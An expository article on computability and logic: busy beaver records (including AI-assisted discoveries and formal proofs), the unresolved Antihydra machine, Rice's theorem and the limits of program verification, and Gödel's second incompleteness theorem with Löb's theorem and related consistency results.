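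AI models entered the record list in autumn 2026. On 22 September, Twitter user Mira claimed to have found a 387-state machine with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model. The September bulletin of BusyBeaverWiki reports further claims of 314 states two days later and 256 by the end of the month. None of these had a machine-checked proof at the time, and the record table omits them. For 254 and 230 states, the table lists ChatGPT as a contributor to the discovery and AI models as contributors to the formal proof. For 215 states, it lists Claude only in connection with the proof.

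Such proofs matter more as the tables get smaller and harder to read. A single wrong entry could produce a machine whose halting has nothing to do with ZF, and no test run would show the mistake, because the broken machine may also run for longer than anyone can watch it. The proof has to link this particular table to the consistency of ZF. Once Rocq has accepted the proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it, but someone still has to check that the theorem describes the right machine and axioms.

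The same machine also gives a bound for PA. PA can prove that if ZF is consistent, then so is PA, so if PA proved that the 215-state machine never halts, it would also prove its own consistency. No machine much smaller than this is on record for PA, even though PA is much weaker than ZF. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 372-state machine for PA by replacing the set theory in Wade's machine with a single axiom scheme strong enough to reproduce PA. In the same month he built a 493-state machine for ZFC with an added axiom about very large infinite sets. That theory is enormously stronger than PA, but its machine has only 121 more states. The state count depends on how briefly someone has managed to write down the axioms and a proof checker, so a new record mostly reflects better compression and is very little evidence of the size of the smallest machine whose halting ZF cannot settle.

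Let b be the true value of BB(215). If we add the single axiom "BB(215) = b" to PA, the resulting system proves that ZF is consistent, even though the axiom is not about sets and only gives the value of one very large number. The proof consists of simulating the machine for b steps and checking that it hasn't halted. BusyBeaverWiki credits this result to Oscar Cunningham.

### Six states and Antihydra

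Raising the lower end of the range from 6 to 7 would require settling every six-state machine, and there are about 33 billion of them after the same pruning. On 30 October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 remained unresolved if equivalent machines are counted as one, or 1,303 if they are counted separately. The first figure was 964 on 8 September. The growing use of AI solvers was a large factor in September's progress, according to BusyBeaverWiki's bulletin for that month. Researchers have also tried a system based on Google's Gemini on machines of this kind.

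Simulation helps far less here than it did with five states. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than

$$10 \uparrow\uparrow (10 \uparrow\uparrow (10 \uparrow\uparrow 8.1))$$

steps, where 10↑↑m is a tower of m tens, each the exponent of the one below. The height of this tower is itself such a tower, whose height is another. The machine does halt, and mxdys established that by reasoning about what its loops compute.

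The best-known of the unresolved machines is Antihydra, which the collaboration picked out in June 2024. Its table has eleven instructions and one gap. Blanchard and colleagues describe what it computes. Start with 8 and apply the rule

$$H(x) = \begin{cases} 3x/2 & \text{if } x \text{ is even} \\ (3x-1)/2 & \text{if } x \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

over and over. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine halts if at some point the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Among these eight terms there are six even numbers and two odd ones, so at this stage it is nowhere near halting.

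The rule resembles the one in the program *Six*, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd n with 3n + 1. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly applying this older rule leads to 1 from every starting number. Mathematicians have not proved it after decades of work, and they have no method for predicting the pattern of odd and even numbers in such sequences.

There is still good reason to think that Antihydra runs forever. Keep a score that goes up by 2 for each even number and down by 1 for each odd one, so that the machine halts if the score falls below zero. Suppose the numbers were odd or even at random, like the toss of a fair coin, and let p be the chance that the score ever drops one point below its current level. Half the time it drops at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall three points, which has probability p³. So

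$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p^3,$$

and the solution that applies is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The score is now so high that it would have to fall by 1,073,720,885 points. The chance of that is p raised to this power, which Blanchard and colleagues put at about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395.

The sequence isn't random, though, and the calculation is not a proof. The collaboration calls such conclusions "probviously" true, a blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor models of this kind have predicted with certainty that machines would halt, only for someone to prove later that they run forever. For one other six-state machine, the estimated chance of halting is about 2/5, which doesn't strongly favor either outcome.

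### No proof yet, or no proof in ZF

Antihydra and the 215-state machine both presumably run forever, but nobody has proved in ZF that either does. There is an argument that no such proof exists for the 215-state machine if ZF is consistent, but there is no similar argument for Antihydra. Someone may find a short proof for Antihydra next year, as people found proofs for the 13 hard five-state machines, some of which had been on a list of unsolved cases since 2003.

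Many famous problems are in the same position as Antihydra. A 25-state machine halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A 15-state machine does the same for a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Both sizes fall between 6 and 215. Determining BB(25) would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, which makes BB(25) hard to determine but is not evidence that ZF cannot prove its value.

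A proof that ZF cannot settle whether Antihydra halts would also show that it never halts. If a program halts, ZF can prove that it does, so if ZF has no proof either way, Antihydra never halts. The independence proof would need some assumption beyond ZF, at the very least that ZF is consistent.

The exact boundary is unknown. In a 2020 survey, Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of BB(10). In June 2025, after the lower bound for BB(6) jumped, he wondered whether to lower the figure for ZFC to 7, 8 or 9. When a reader asked why a large number should have anything to do with independence, he replied that he had no idea.

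The reader had a point. The six-state record holder provably halts despite its extremely long run, so the length of that run puts nothing beyond the reach of the axioms. Another reader gave a better reason for lowering the estimate, which is that these run times show how much complicated behaviour fits into a few states. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), but they present this as continuing a tradition and open their paper with Brady's failed prediction about BB(5).

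## What the limits mean for verifying ordinary programs

The 215-state machine was built to search for a contradiction, and Antihydra turned up in an exhaustive list of small machines. People who verify software usually start with a program written to do a job, and they want to know more than whether it halts, such as whether it sorts every list correctly or can ever crash. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method answers questions like these either.

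### Rice's theorem

A program's *behavior* is what it outputs on each input, with running forever counted as one possible outcome. Rice's theorem shows that if a property depends only on behavior, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

Take the property of computing squares, and suppose that a program R could always tell which programs have it. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we could write a new program t:

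```
input n
run p on x and ignore the result
output n × n
```

If p halts on x, then t outputs the square of every n. If p runs forever on x, then t never reaches its last line and outputs nothing. We could therefore use R's answer about t to determine whether p halts on x. Writing t is routine and we never have to run it, so R would let us decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

The general proof replaces the last line of t with any program b that has the property. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. If p halts on x, then t behaves like b and has the property; otherwise, t runs forever on every input and lacks it. If the program that always runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, and a program that decides one also decides the other.

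The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it declares every variable it uses, which another program can easily check. The theorem also does not apply to questions such as "does p halt on input 0 within 1,000 steps?", which we can answer by running p for up to 1,000 steps. Halting within a step limit is not a property of behavior, because two programs with the same behavior can take different numbers of steps.

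Rice's theorem also does not imply that any one given program is impossible to verify. Such programs do exist, but finding one takes a separate argument. Let D be the program that searches ZFC for a proof that D itself never halts, and consider:

```
input n
run D for n steps
if D has halted, output n × n + 1
otherwise, output n × n
```

If ZFC is consistent, D never halts, so this program correctly computes squares. But ZFC cannot prove the program correct, because such a proof would also show that D never halts. The one-line program "output n × n" gives the same outputs and is trivial to prove correct. Whether a program can be proved correct therefore depends on how it is written, and a verifier who cannot prove one version correct can ask for another.

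### Some questions are harder than others

Three common questions about programs are all undecidable, but they differ in which answers a patient search can confirm:

| Question | Can a search always confirm "yes"? | Can a search always confirm "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program halt on this input? | Yes, by running it | No |
| Does it avoid a bad state on every input? | No | Yes, by finding a run that reaches one |
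| Does it halt on every input? | No | No |

To find a bad state, such as a crash or a division by zero, a search can run the program for one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on, eventually reaching every step of every run. Proving that no run reaches a bad state is as hard as proving that a program never halts.

No search can confirm every correct "yes" to the question of whether a program halts on every input, and no search can confirm every correct "no". Given any program p and input x, we can write two programs. *Ignore* disregards its own input and runs p on x. *Count*, on input n, runs p on x for n steps, then loops forever if p has halted and halts if it hasn't. If p runs forever on x, *Ignore* never halts and *Count* halts on every input. If p halts on x, *Ignore* halts on every input and *Count* loops forever when n is large enough. So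 whenever p runs forever on x, a search that could confirm every correct "no" would establish this from *Ignore*, and one that could confirm every correct "yes" would establish it from *Count*. Either search, combined with running p on x, would decide the halting problem, which no program can do.

Even a correct answer to every question about halting on a single input would not be enough to decide whether a program halts on all inputs. A search could use those answers to find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one, but no finite number of answers covers every input. Engineers face this harder kind of question even with software meant to run indefinitely, such as a web server, when they ask whether it eventually answers every request.

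### What a verifier has to give up

An ideal automatic verifier would take any program as input, always give an answer and always be right. Rice's theorem rules out this combination for any property it covers, so the designers of real tools give up one of the three.

Some tools may return "don't know". The deciders used to settle which five-state Turing machines halt work this way, and so does any tool that stops when it reaches a time limit.

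Others raise false alarms. For example, suppose a tool records only the range of values a variable can take, and it checks *Odd*, which adds 2 to n until n equals 1,000,000. Since n starts at 1 and keeps growing, the tool records "1 or more". That range includes 1,000,000, so the tool warns that the loop may end, although it never does. A tool that records whether n is odd or even would give no false alarm here, but it would give one for other programs. Both tools are reliable when they report that a state is unreachable, because they cover every value that can occur and some that can't. Testing, by contrast, never reports a crash that didn't happen, but it misses crashes on inputs nobody tried.

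The designer of a verification tool can also leave the hard part of the proof to the programmer. In the programming language Dafny, programmers write down what a piece of code may assume, what it must achieve, and the invariants of its loops, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets this specification. Checking a complete proof is mechanical, so such a tool can in principle verify any program for which someone supplies a proof, but there is no guarantee that anyone will find one.

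Finally, a designer can restrict which programs the language allows. Type checkers reject a program that adds a number to a word, even if that line would never run. Stricter languages allow only programs that halt.

### Proving that a loop ends

In a 1949 talk, Alan Turing described the usual way to prove that a program halts. He suggested that the programmer name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops (Apt and Olderog, 2019, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*). Robert Floyd later generalized this to any quantity that decreases at each step and cannot decrease forever. Such a quantity is called a *ranking function*.

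Apt and Olderog illustrate it with a program that divides x by y using only subtraction, where all the variables are natural numbers:

```
r = x
q = 0
while y ≤ r:
    r = r − y
    q = q + 1
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, while q counts from 0 to 3. Every round preserves the invariant x = r + y·q, because r decreases by y and y·q increases by y. When the loop ends, r is less than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

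This argument proves only *partial correctness*, which means that if the program halts, its answer is right. If y is 0, r never changes and the loop runs forever, but the proof still holds because it covers only runs that end. *Total correctness* also requires the program to halt, so we must assume that y is at least 1. The ranking function is r. Each round reduces r by at least 1, and r never becomes negative because the loop subtracts y only when y ≤ r. The loop therefore ends after at most x rounds. Whether a program halts on every input is the hardest of the three questions in general, but a few lines of algebra answer it for this program.

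Every loop that always ends has a ranking function: the number of rounds still to go. It is difficult to describe that number in a way that lets us prove it falls each round. If we let *Six* start from any number, n itself is not a ranking function, because the program sometimes replaces n with 3n + 1. The number of rounds left is a ranking function only if the Collatz conjecture is true.

The value of a ranking function can be a pair (a, b) of natural numbers instead of a single number. Suppose each step either lowers b and leaves a unchanged, or lowers a and resets b to any natural number. Then a can fall only finitely often, and b can fall only finitely often between reductions of a, so the process must end, however large b becomes after a reset.

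Some proofs need more elaborate orderings, whose values are infinite ordinal numbers. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein used them to prove that a certain arithmetic process reaches zero from every starting number. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this general statement, although it can prove the result for each starting number separately, because each case says only that a particular computation halts. The general statement is independent of PA even though it does not involve a program that searches for proofs. It can be proved in ZFC, whose stronger axioms mathematicians already use.

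Programs can often find ranking functions without help. Microsoft's T2, for example, can prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return.

### Languages in which every program halts

A language designer can guarantee halting by allowing only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start, or by allowing a function to call itself only on a smaller part of its input. The proof assistant Rocq uses the second rule, and its consistency depends on that rule. A proof in Rocq is a program whose result has a type corresponding to the statement being proved. A function that only calls itself never returns a result, so without the rule it could be given any type, including the type of a false statement. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) show in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that such a function proves a contradiction in a few lines when the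 recursion check is switched off.

The price of the guarantee is that the language cannot contain its own interpreter. Let L be a language in which every program halts on every input. Suppose that L programs can take the texts of L programs as input, and that one of them, I, is an interpreter, so that I(p, x) is the output of program p on input x. If L lets us call I and add 1, we can write the program

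$$d(x) = I(x, x) + 1.$$

Running d on its own text gives

$$d(d) = I(d, d) + 1 = d(d) + 1,$$

which no number satisfies. In an ordinary language the same definition causes no contradiction, because d runs forever on its own text and has no output. In L, d must have an output, so I cannot exist.

Yet an interpreter for L always halts, because it only runs programs that halt. L therefore excludes some programs that always halt, along with all those that don't.

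L can contain an interpreter with a step limit, which returns "out of time" if the program it runs exceeds that limit. A programmer can also put a limit of 10^100 rounds on any loop. The loop then provably ends, but no computer will ever reach the limit. Knowing that a program halts is therefore of little use without some idea of how long it takes and whether its answer is right.

### Cook's theorem

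In 1969 Tony Hoare published a set of rules for proving programs correct. They concern statements of the form {P} S {Q}, which means that if P is true before program S runs, and S halts, then Q is true afterwards. There is a rule for each kind of instruction. The one for loops is

$$\frac{\{P \wedge B\}\; S\; \{P\}}{\{P\}\;\text{while } B \text{ do } S\;\{P \wedge \neg B\}}$$

In words, if one round of the loop preserves P, then P is still true when the loop ends, and the loop's condition B is false. The rule of consequence lets a proof use facts about numbers. Hoare's proof for the division program needs only two such facts. One is that x = x + y·0. The other is that if x = r + y·q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q).

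In *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, Cook (1978) asked whether rules like these are enough to prove every true statement of this form. The rules are not enough if the facts about numbers come from a formal system such as PA. The statement {true} S {false} is true exactly when S never halts on any input, because no halting run could make "false" true. A system that proved every true statement of this kind, and no false ones, would let us list all such programs and so decide the halting problem.

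The gap could come from the rules for programs or from the axioms for numbers. To separate the two, Cook supposed that a proof could use every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. Nobody could check such proofs mechanically, because no program can list these truths. But Cook proved that under this assumption the rules can derive every true statement {P} S {Q}, so the gap comes from the axioms for numbers.

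The hard part of his proof is finding an invariant for every loop. Suppose {P} while B do S {Q} is true, and let the invariant be "the variables have values that the loop can reach from a starting point where P is true". It holds at the start, after zero rounds, and each further round preserves it. When B is false, the loop has ended, so Q must be true by assumption. Arithmetic can express this invariant because a single number can encode a finite run.

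This invariant rarely helps in practice. To use it, one has to prove that Q is true whenever the loop reaches values at which B is false, which is the original claim translated into arithmetic. Cook's theorem therefore doesn't make the proof easier, but it does mean that if PA and Hoare's rules cannot prove a true statement about a program, extra rules about programs won't help unless they bring in new truths of arithmetic.

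The theorem holds only if the assertion language can describe every set of values that a program can reach. Arithmetic with addition and multiplication meets this condition, but arithmetic with addition alone does not. Consider a program that computes x times y by repeated addition, stores the result in z, then does the same again and stores the result in w. At the end, z = w. Proving this with Hoare's rules requires an assertion about the point between the two loops, and the only one strong enough amounts to z = x·y, which a language without multiplication cannot express. The rules fail to prove z = w even though the truth of every statement in that language is decidable.

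Cook's programming language was also small, with no recursive procedures or data structures. Edmund Clarke later proved that for languages with rich enough procedures, including procedures that take other procedures as inputs, no system of rules is complete in Cook's sense. Halting is undecidable in these languages even when the variables can take only finitely many values, so adding all the truths about those values does not make the rules complete. Apt and Olderog explain that a similar completeness theorem for total correctness requires that the language can express the number of rounds each loop takes.

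Cook warned that published rules for procedure calls usually contained technical errors, and he had found some in earlier versions of his own paper. Apt and Olderog describe another that he missed. His definition of the programming language allowed a newly declared variable to start with a value left over from an old one. Under that definition, his rules could not prove some true statements. The theorem failed because of the definition, not because any truth of arithmetic was missing. Cook published a correction in 1981.

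### Does finite memory make a difference?

Real computers have finite memory, so halting is decidable for the programs that run on them. One could therefore object that none of these limits applies to actual software.

The objection is correct, but waiting for a program to repeat a configuration is not a practical way to tell whether it halts. A kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A computer performing 10^18 steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 steps by now, enough to go through every state of a 118-bit memory, which is less than 15 bytes.

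For many programs, a cleverer method can avoid going through the states one by one, but the argument that rules out a general method for halting also works with a time limit. Suppose a program H correctly answers every question of the form "does p halt on input x within T steps?". Fix a large T and write a program q that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts on its own text within T steps. The program q loops forever if H answers "yes" and halts if H answers "no".

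Now run q on its own text. H cannot answer "yes", because q would then loop forever and the answer would be wrong. So H answers "no" and q halts. For "no" to be right, q must have taken more than T steps. Let c be the number of steps that q spends on preparing the question and acting on the answer. The rest of its time goes on running H, so

$$\text{steps taken by } H > T - c.$$

When T is large, c is much smaller than T, because c depends only on the length of q's text and the number of digits in T. H can therefore answer this question hardly any faster than by running q for T steps. The same construction, applied to memory instead of time, shows that a program that decides halting for every program with m bits of memory must itself use about m bits.

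Like the original proof, this one produces a hard question for each H but doesn't show that other questions are hard. If we change the target in *Odd* from 1,000,000 to 10^100 and give n 350 bits of memory, no computer could run the program long enough for n to grow as large as the target. The program still never halts, because n is always odd. n stays odd even if it overflows and starts again from a small number, since an overflow subtracts 2^350, which is even.

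### What goes wrong in verified software

Engineers have verified some large programs despite these limits. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The seL4 project notes that the proof also rules out classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows.

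The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the machine and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiled code on some processors, so users of those processors no longer need to trust the compiler. Faults may remain in the handwritten assembly, the start-up code and the code that manages the processor's caches. The project adds that verification could in theory cover these parts too, so the gap comes from unfinished work rather than incompleteness.

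CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. Monniaux and Boulmé looked for places where CompCert could still go wrong. The verified part builds a list of instructions, which unverified code then expands and prints as text. In one bug, the printing code put the arguments of a rarely used arithmetic instruction in the wrong order. In another, on four types of processor, a mistake in the code for copying memory led CompCert to produce incorrect programs without warning.

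Other faults were in the specification, which wrongly stated that certain operations on several processors left particular registers unchanged. These mistakes seem not to have caused any incorrect output, because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But a programmer could have added an optimization that relied on the false statement, proved the optimization correct, and still had a compiler that produced wrong code.

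*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during more than eight months of searching three verified systems that coordinate several servers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. One server crashed because its programmers assumed that a request would always arrive in one piece. Another accepted duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Two of the tool bugs could cause the checker to accept incorrect programs.

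Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests that the proofs eliminated the errors they covered.

More recent work has focused on specifications, where a mistake can make a proof worthless. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found errors in the specifications of C code that had already passed verification, including one that may have gone unnoticed for several years. Its method includes a search for points in the program that no run can reach, since a tool will accept any claim about them. *MutDafny* (2025) introduces small errors into verified Dafny programs. If an altered program still passes, the specification may be too weak to exclude the error.

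A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to build verified software, lets the agents submit a formal proof that a specification is wrong. These proofs exposed 38 defective specifications in 9 of the benchmark's 43 projects. Three were impossible to satisfy because they had to hold for any method of comparing keys, including methods that don't order the keys consistently. Seven in another project omitted conditions on the permitted inputs.

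None of these faults arose because the axioms failed to settle a statement that someone needed. This is only limited evidence that independence is harmless, because the studies mostly covered software with complete proofs, and a project stopped by an independent statement would not have one.

There are better reasons to expect such cases to be rare. Programmers usually have some idea of why a loop works, and they can tend to express it as a simple invariant and a ranking function. The logic of a proof assistant such as Rocq is also far stronger than PA, so it can handle much more elaborate arguments than most software needs. An engineer who can't find a proof can also rewrite the program or add a step limit. The expense of writing proofs is a more familiar obstacle. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement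 about whether formal verification is practical beyond a few costly, life-critical projects. If independence ever has stopped a project, the people working on it may not have known, because to someone looking for a proof, an independent statement looks the same as one that is merely hard to prove.

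## Why a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency

An inconsistent formal system proves every program correct, so a proof that a program is correct is only as trustworthy as the system used to prove it. Anyone who relies on such proofs would therefore like a proof that the system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

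### The program C

The program *Search* looks for a contradiction in PA. Let *C* be the corresponding program for any formal system F:

```
for each string y, shortest first:
    if y is a proof in F of 0 = 1:
        halt
```

Fenner uses a version that looks for any statement F proves along with its negation. This version is equivalent, because every inconsistent system proves 0 = 1 and every system containing Q proves its negation. So "C never halts" expresses, in the language of F, that F is consistent. The second theorem is that F cannot prove this statement if it is true.

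### The argument about D, inside F

The program D searches F for a proof that D never halts. If D halts, F is inconsistent, so C halts too. If F is consistent and can prove "if D halts, then C halts", it cannot prove "C never halts", because it would then also prove "D never halts".

The remaining work is to show that F proves the conditional. Write □A for the statement, in the language of F, that F proves A. Since a program can search for a proof of A, □A says that this search halts. The derivation needs three facts about □:

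- *Trace*: if F proves A, then F proves □A.
- *Join*: F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- *General trace*: F proves □A → □□A.

Trace holds because the search for a proof of A halts if there is one, and F proves every halting fact. Join holds because putting together proofs of A → B and A and adding B as a last line gives a proof of B. General trace is the reasoning behind Trace carried out within F. F has to prove that it can verify every successful search for a proof of A, which takes more than verifying one finished run. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, puts the full argument for PA at about a dozen pages of tedious work. Logicians call the three facts the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions.

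Let N be the statement "D never halts". F can prove each of the following lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □N → ¬N | D halts if there is a proof of N |
| 2 | □(□N → ¬N) | line 1 and Trace |
| 3 | □□N → □¬N | line 2 and Join |
| 4 | □N → □□N | General trace |
| 5 | □N → □¬N | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □N → □(0 = 1) | line 5, since N and ¬N together give 0 = 1 |
| 7 | ¬N → □N | D halts only if it finds a proof of N |
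| 8 | ¬N → □(0 = 1) | lines 6 and 7 |

Line 8 is the conditional that if D halts, so does C. PA and ZFC meet all three conditions, but *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes that Q cannot prove this conditional. Q doesn't prove its own consistency either, but logicians needed a different argument to show it.

The conditions depend on how F describes its own proofs, and a bad description can make the theorem seem to fail. Some very weak systems are real exceptions, which Willard (2011) exploits in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, but other exceptions are only apparent. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a deliberately silly example that amounts to making C ignore any proof whose last line is 0 = 1. F easily proves that the rewritten program never halts. If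 F is consistent, no such proof exists, so the altered description still picks out exactly the theorems of F. But F cannot prove Join for it. If it could, F could prove that proofs of 1 = 1 and 1 ≠ 1 would combine into an accepted proof of 0 = 1. Since the description forbids such a proof, F could conclude that it doesn't prove 1 ≠ 1, and so prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel*, Feferman constructed a subtler description that is correct about every particular axiom and still yields a provable "consistency" statement. He then worked out general conditions that exclude such cases.

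### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if F proves □S → S for some statement S, then F already proves S. This follows from the second theorem in a few lines:

1. Suppose F proves □S → S, and let G be F with the added axiom ¬S.
2. G proves ¬□S, because □S would give S.
3. A contradiction in G would give a proof of S in F, by the usual method of assuming the opposite. F can verify this, so in G the statement ¬□S implies that G is consistent.
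4. G therefore proves its own consistency. By the second theorem, G is inconsistent.
5. Since F with the axiom ¬S is inconsistent, F proves S.

Pakhomov and colleagues remark that Löb's theorem is the second incompleteness theorem restated for F with ¬S added. Conversely, taking S to be 0 = 1 in Löb's theorem gives the second theorem. If F proved "F does not prove 0 = 1", it would also prove "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

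Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about a statement that asserts its own provability. The corresponding program, *Hopeful*, obtains its own text as D does and then looks for the opposite proof:

```
for each string y, shortest first:
    if y is a proof in F of "the program with text me halts":
        halt
```

If F proves that *Hopeful* halts, the program finds the proof and halts; otherwise, it searches forever. Neither outcome is self-contradictory, so it is not obvious which one occurs. But F can prove from the program's text that if F proves "*Hopeful* halts", then *Hopeful* halts. By Löb's theorem, F therefore proves "*Hopeful* halts", so the program finds a proof and halts.

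### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

The simplest reflection principle for F, which says that whatever F proves is true, is the collection of all statements □S → S. If F is consistent, it cannot prove all of them, because by Löb's theorem it proves □S → S only when it also proves S, in which case the conditional adds nothing.

For the false statement "*Odd* halts", PA's reflection principle is "if PA proves that *Odd* halts, then *Odd* halts". Since PA proves that *Odd* doesn't halt, the principle reduces to "PA does not prove that *Odd* halts". This is equivalent to saying that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including "*Odd* halts". PA can therefore prove that *Odd* runs forever, but it cannot prove that it has no proof that *Odd* halts.

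Nobody has settled whether Antihydra ever halts. Someone who trusts PA will agree that if PA proves Antihydra never halts, then Antihydra never halts. But by Löb's theorem, a proof of that conditional in PA would yield a PA proof that Antihydra never halts.

F can still use a proof that somebody has written down. For any given string y, F proves "if y is a proof of S, then S", because F can prove S by copying out y if y is a proof of S, and can prove that y isn't one by checking it otherwise. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with first noticing the difference between a given proof and the claim that a proof exists. The difficulty arises when F has to reason about proofs that nobody has produced yet.

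Some reflection principles are also stronger than others. For statements of the form "P never halts", adding the axiom that F is consistent is enough to give reflection, since a consistent F proves such a statement only if it is true. For statements of the form "P halts", reflection means that F is sound about halting, which is a stronger claim than consistency. Let F₁ be F with the added axiom that F is consistent. If F is sound about halting, then so is F₁, and so F₁ is consistent. F₁ cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that F is sound about halting.

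### What a self-proof would be worth

An inconsistent F also proves "C never halts". *The Unprovability of Consistency* concludes that even if a consistent system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reason to think the system consistent. Finding such a proof in PA or ZFC would show that the system is inconsistent, by the second theorem.

This result did the most damage to David Hilbert's plan, from the 1920s, to justify reasoning about infinite sets by showing, with elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that it never leads to a contradiction. Such a proof would have been valuable because it would not have relied on the methods in doubt. But ZFC proves everything that PA proves, so if ZFC cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, neither can PA or any other part of ZFC.

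A stronger system can prove the consistency of a weaker one, as ZFC does for PA. Such a proof does little to reassure someone who doubts the weaker system, since the stronger one assumes even more. A useful consistency proof has to start from assumptions that are more convincing than the system itself, or at least doubtful for different reasons.

### Gentzen's proof for PA

Gerhard Gentzen found such a proof for PA in 1936. It resembles the use of a ranking function to show that a loop ends. The values are ordinals below one called ε₀, which we can write as finite expressions in powers of ω, for example

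$$\omega^{\omega+1} + \omega\cdot 3 + 5.$$

A program can determine which of two such expressions is smaller. In the form that became standard, the argument assigns one of these ordinals to every proof in PA. It also gives a mechanical procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA proved 0 = 1, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so PA is consistent.

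Assigning the ordinals and checking the procedure takes only elementary arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA. The proof also assumes that no descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ goes on forever. PA can prove the corresponding induction principle up to each smaller ordinal, such as ω^ω or ω^(ω^ω), with a separate proof for each. It cannot prove the principle for all of them at once, since it would then prove its own consistency.

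Gentzen's assumptions are therefore neither simply stronger nor simply weaker than PA. They include induction over a much longer ordering, but only for very simple properties, whereas PA allows induction for every property it can express. Gentzen's proof may reassure someone who worries about induction for complicated properties, but it offers little to someone who finds induction up to ε₀ just as mysterious as PA.

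### Willard's weak systems

Dan Willard looked for consistent systems that do prove their own consistency. Each of his systems has an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including this one. The axiom refers to itself by the same kind of trick that gives D its own text. Adding such an axiom to PA would make the enlarged system inconsistent, because it would prove its own consistency and still meet the three conditions. Willard found weaker systems that stay consistent with the axiom added.

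These systems cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. This matters because multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Starting from 1, n doublings give 2ⁿ, which has n + 1 binary digits, while n squarings starting from 2 give 2^(2ⁿ), which has 2ⁿ + 1. To prove statements about its own proofs, a system has to represent them as numbers, and a proof about a proof needs a much larger number than the original. A system that cannot prove such large numbers exist may be unable to complete the argument for the second theorem.

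Willard describes two versions of this trade-off. Some systems keep addition for all numbers and prove their own consistency for proofs by semantic tableaux, a method that lacks the ordinary rule for getting B from A and A → B. Without that rule, two proofs are harder to combine into one. Other systems can prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, but they give up even the principle that every number has a next one. Earlier work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others shows that natural systems which keep that principle cannot prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs.

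None of these systems contains Q, which seriously limits their use for reasoning about programs. The evidence that they are consistent comes from Willard's proofs about them, which use ordinary mathematics. A system's proof of its own consistency adds no evidence, because it only repeats an axiom.

### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Sergei Artemov argues that the second theorem doesn't rule out a proof of PA's consistency in PA. He treats consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each possible proof, saying that this particular proof contains no contradiction. PA can prove each statement separately by checking the string. Artemov also requires a program s that takes any string x and outputs a proof in PA that x is not a proof of 0 = 1, and a single proof in PA that s always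 succeeds. He calls the program and this proof together a *selector proof*.

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) explains how s works. PA cannot define truth for all its own statements, but it can define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a proof x, s finds a level high enough for every line of x. It then writes a proof in PA that the axioms used in x are true and that each step preserves truth, so every line of x is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, x doesn't end with it. Truth is the invariant here, as oddness is for *Odd*, but more complex proofs need a more complex definition of truth.

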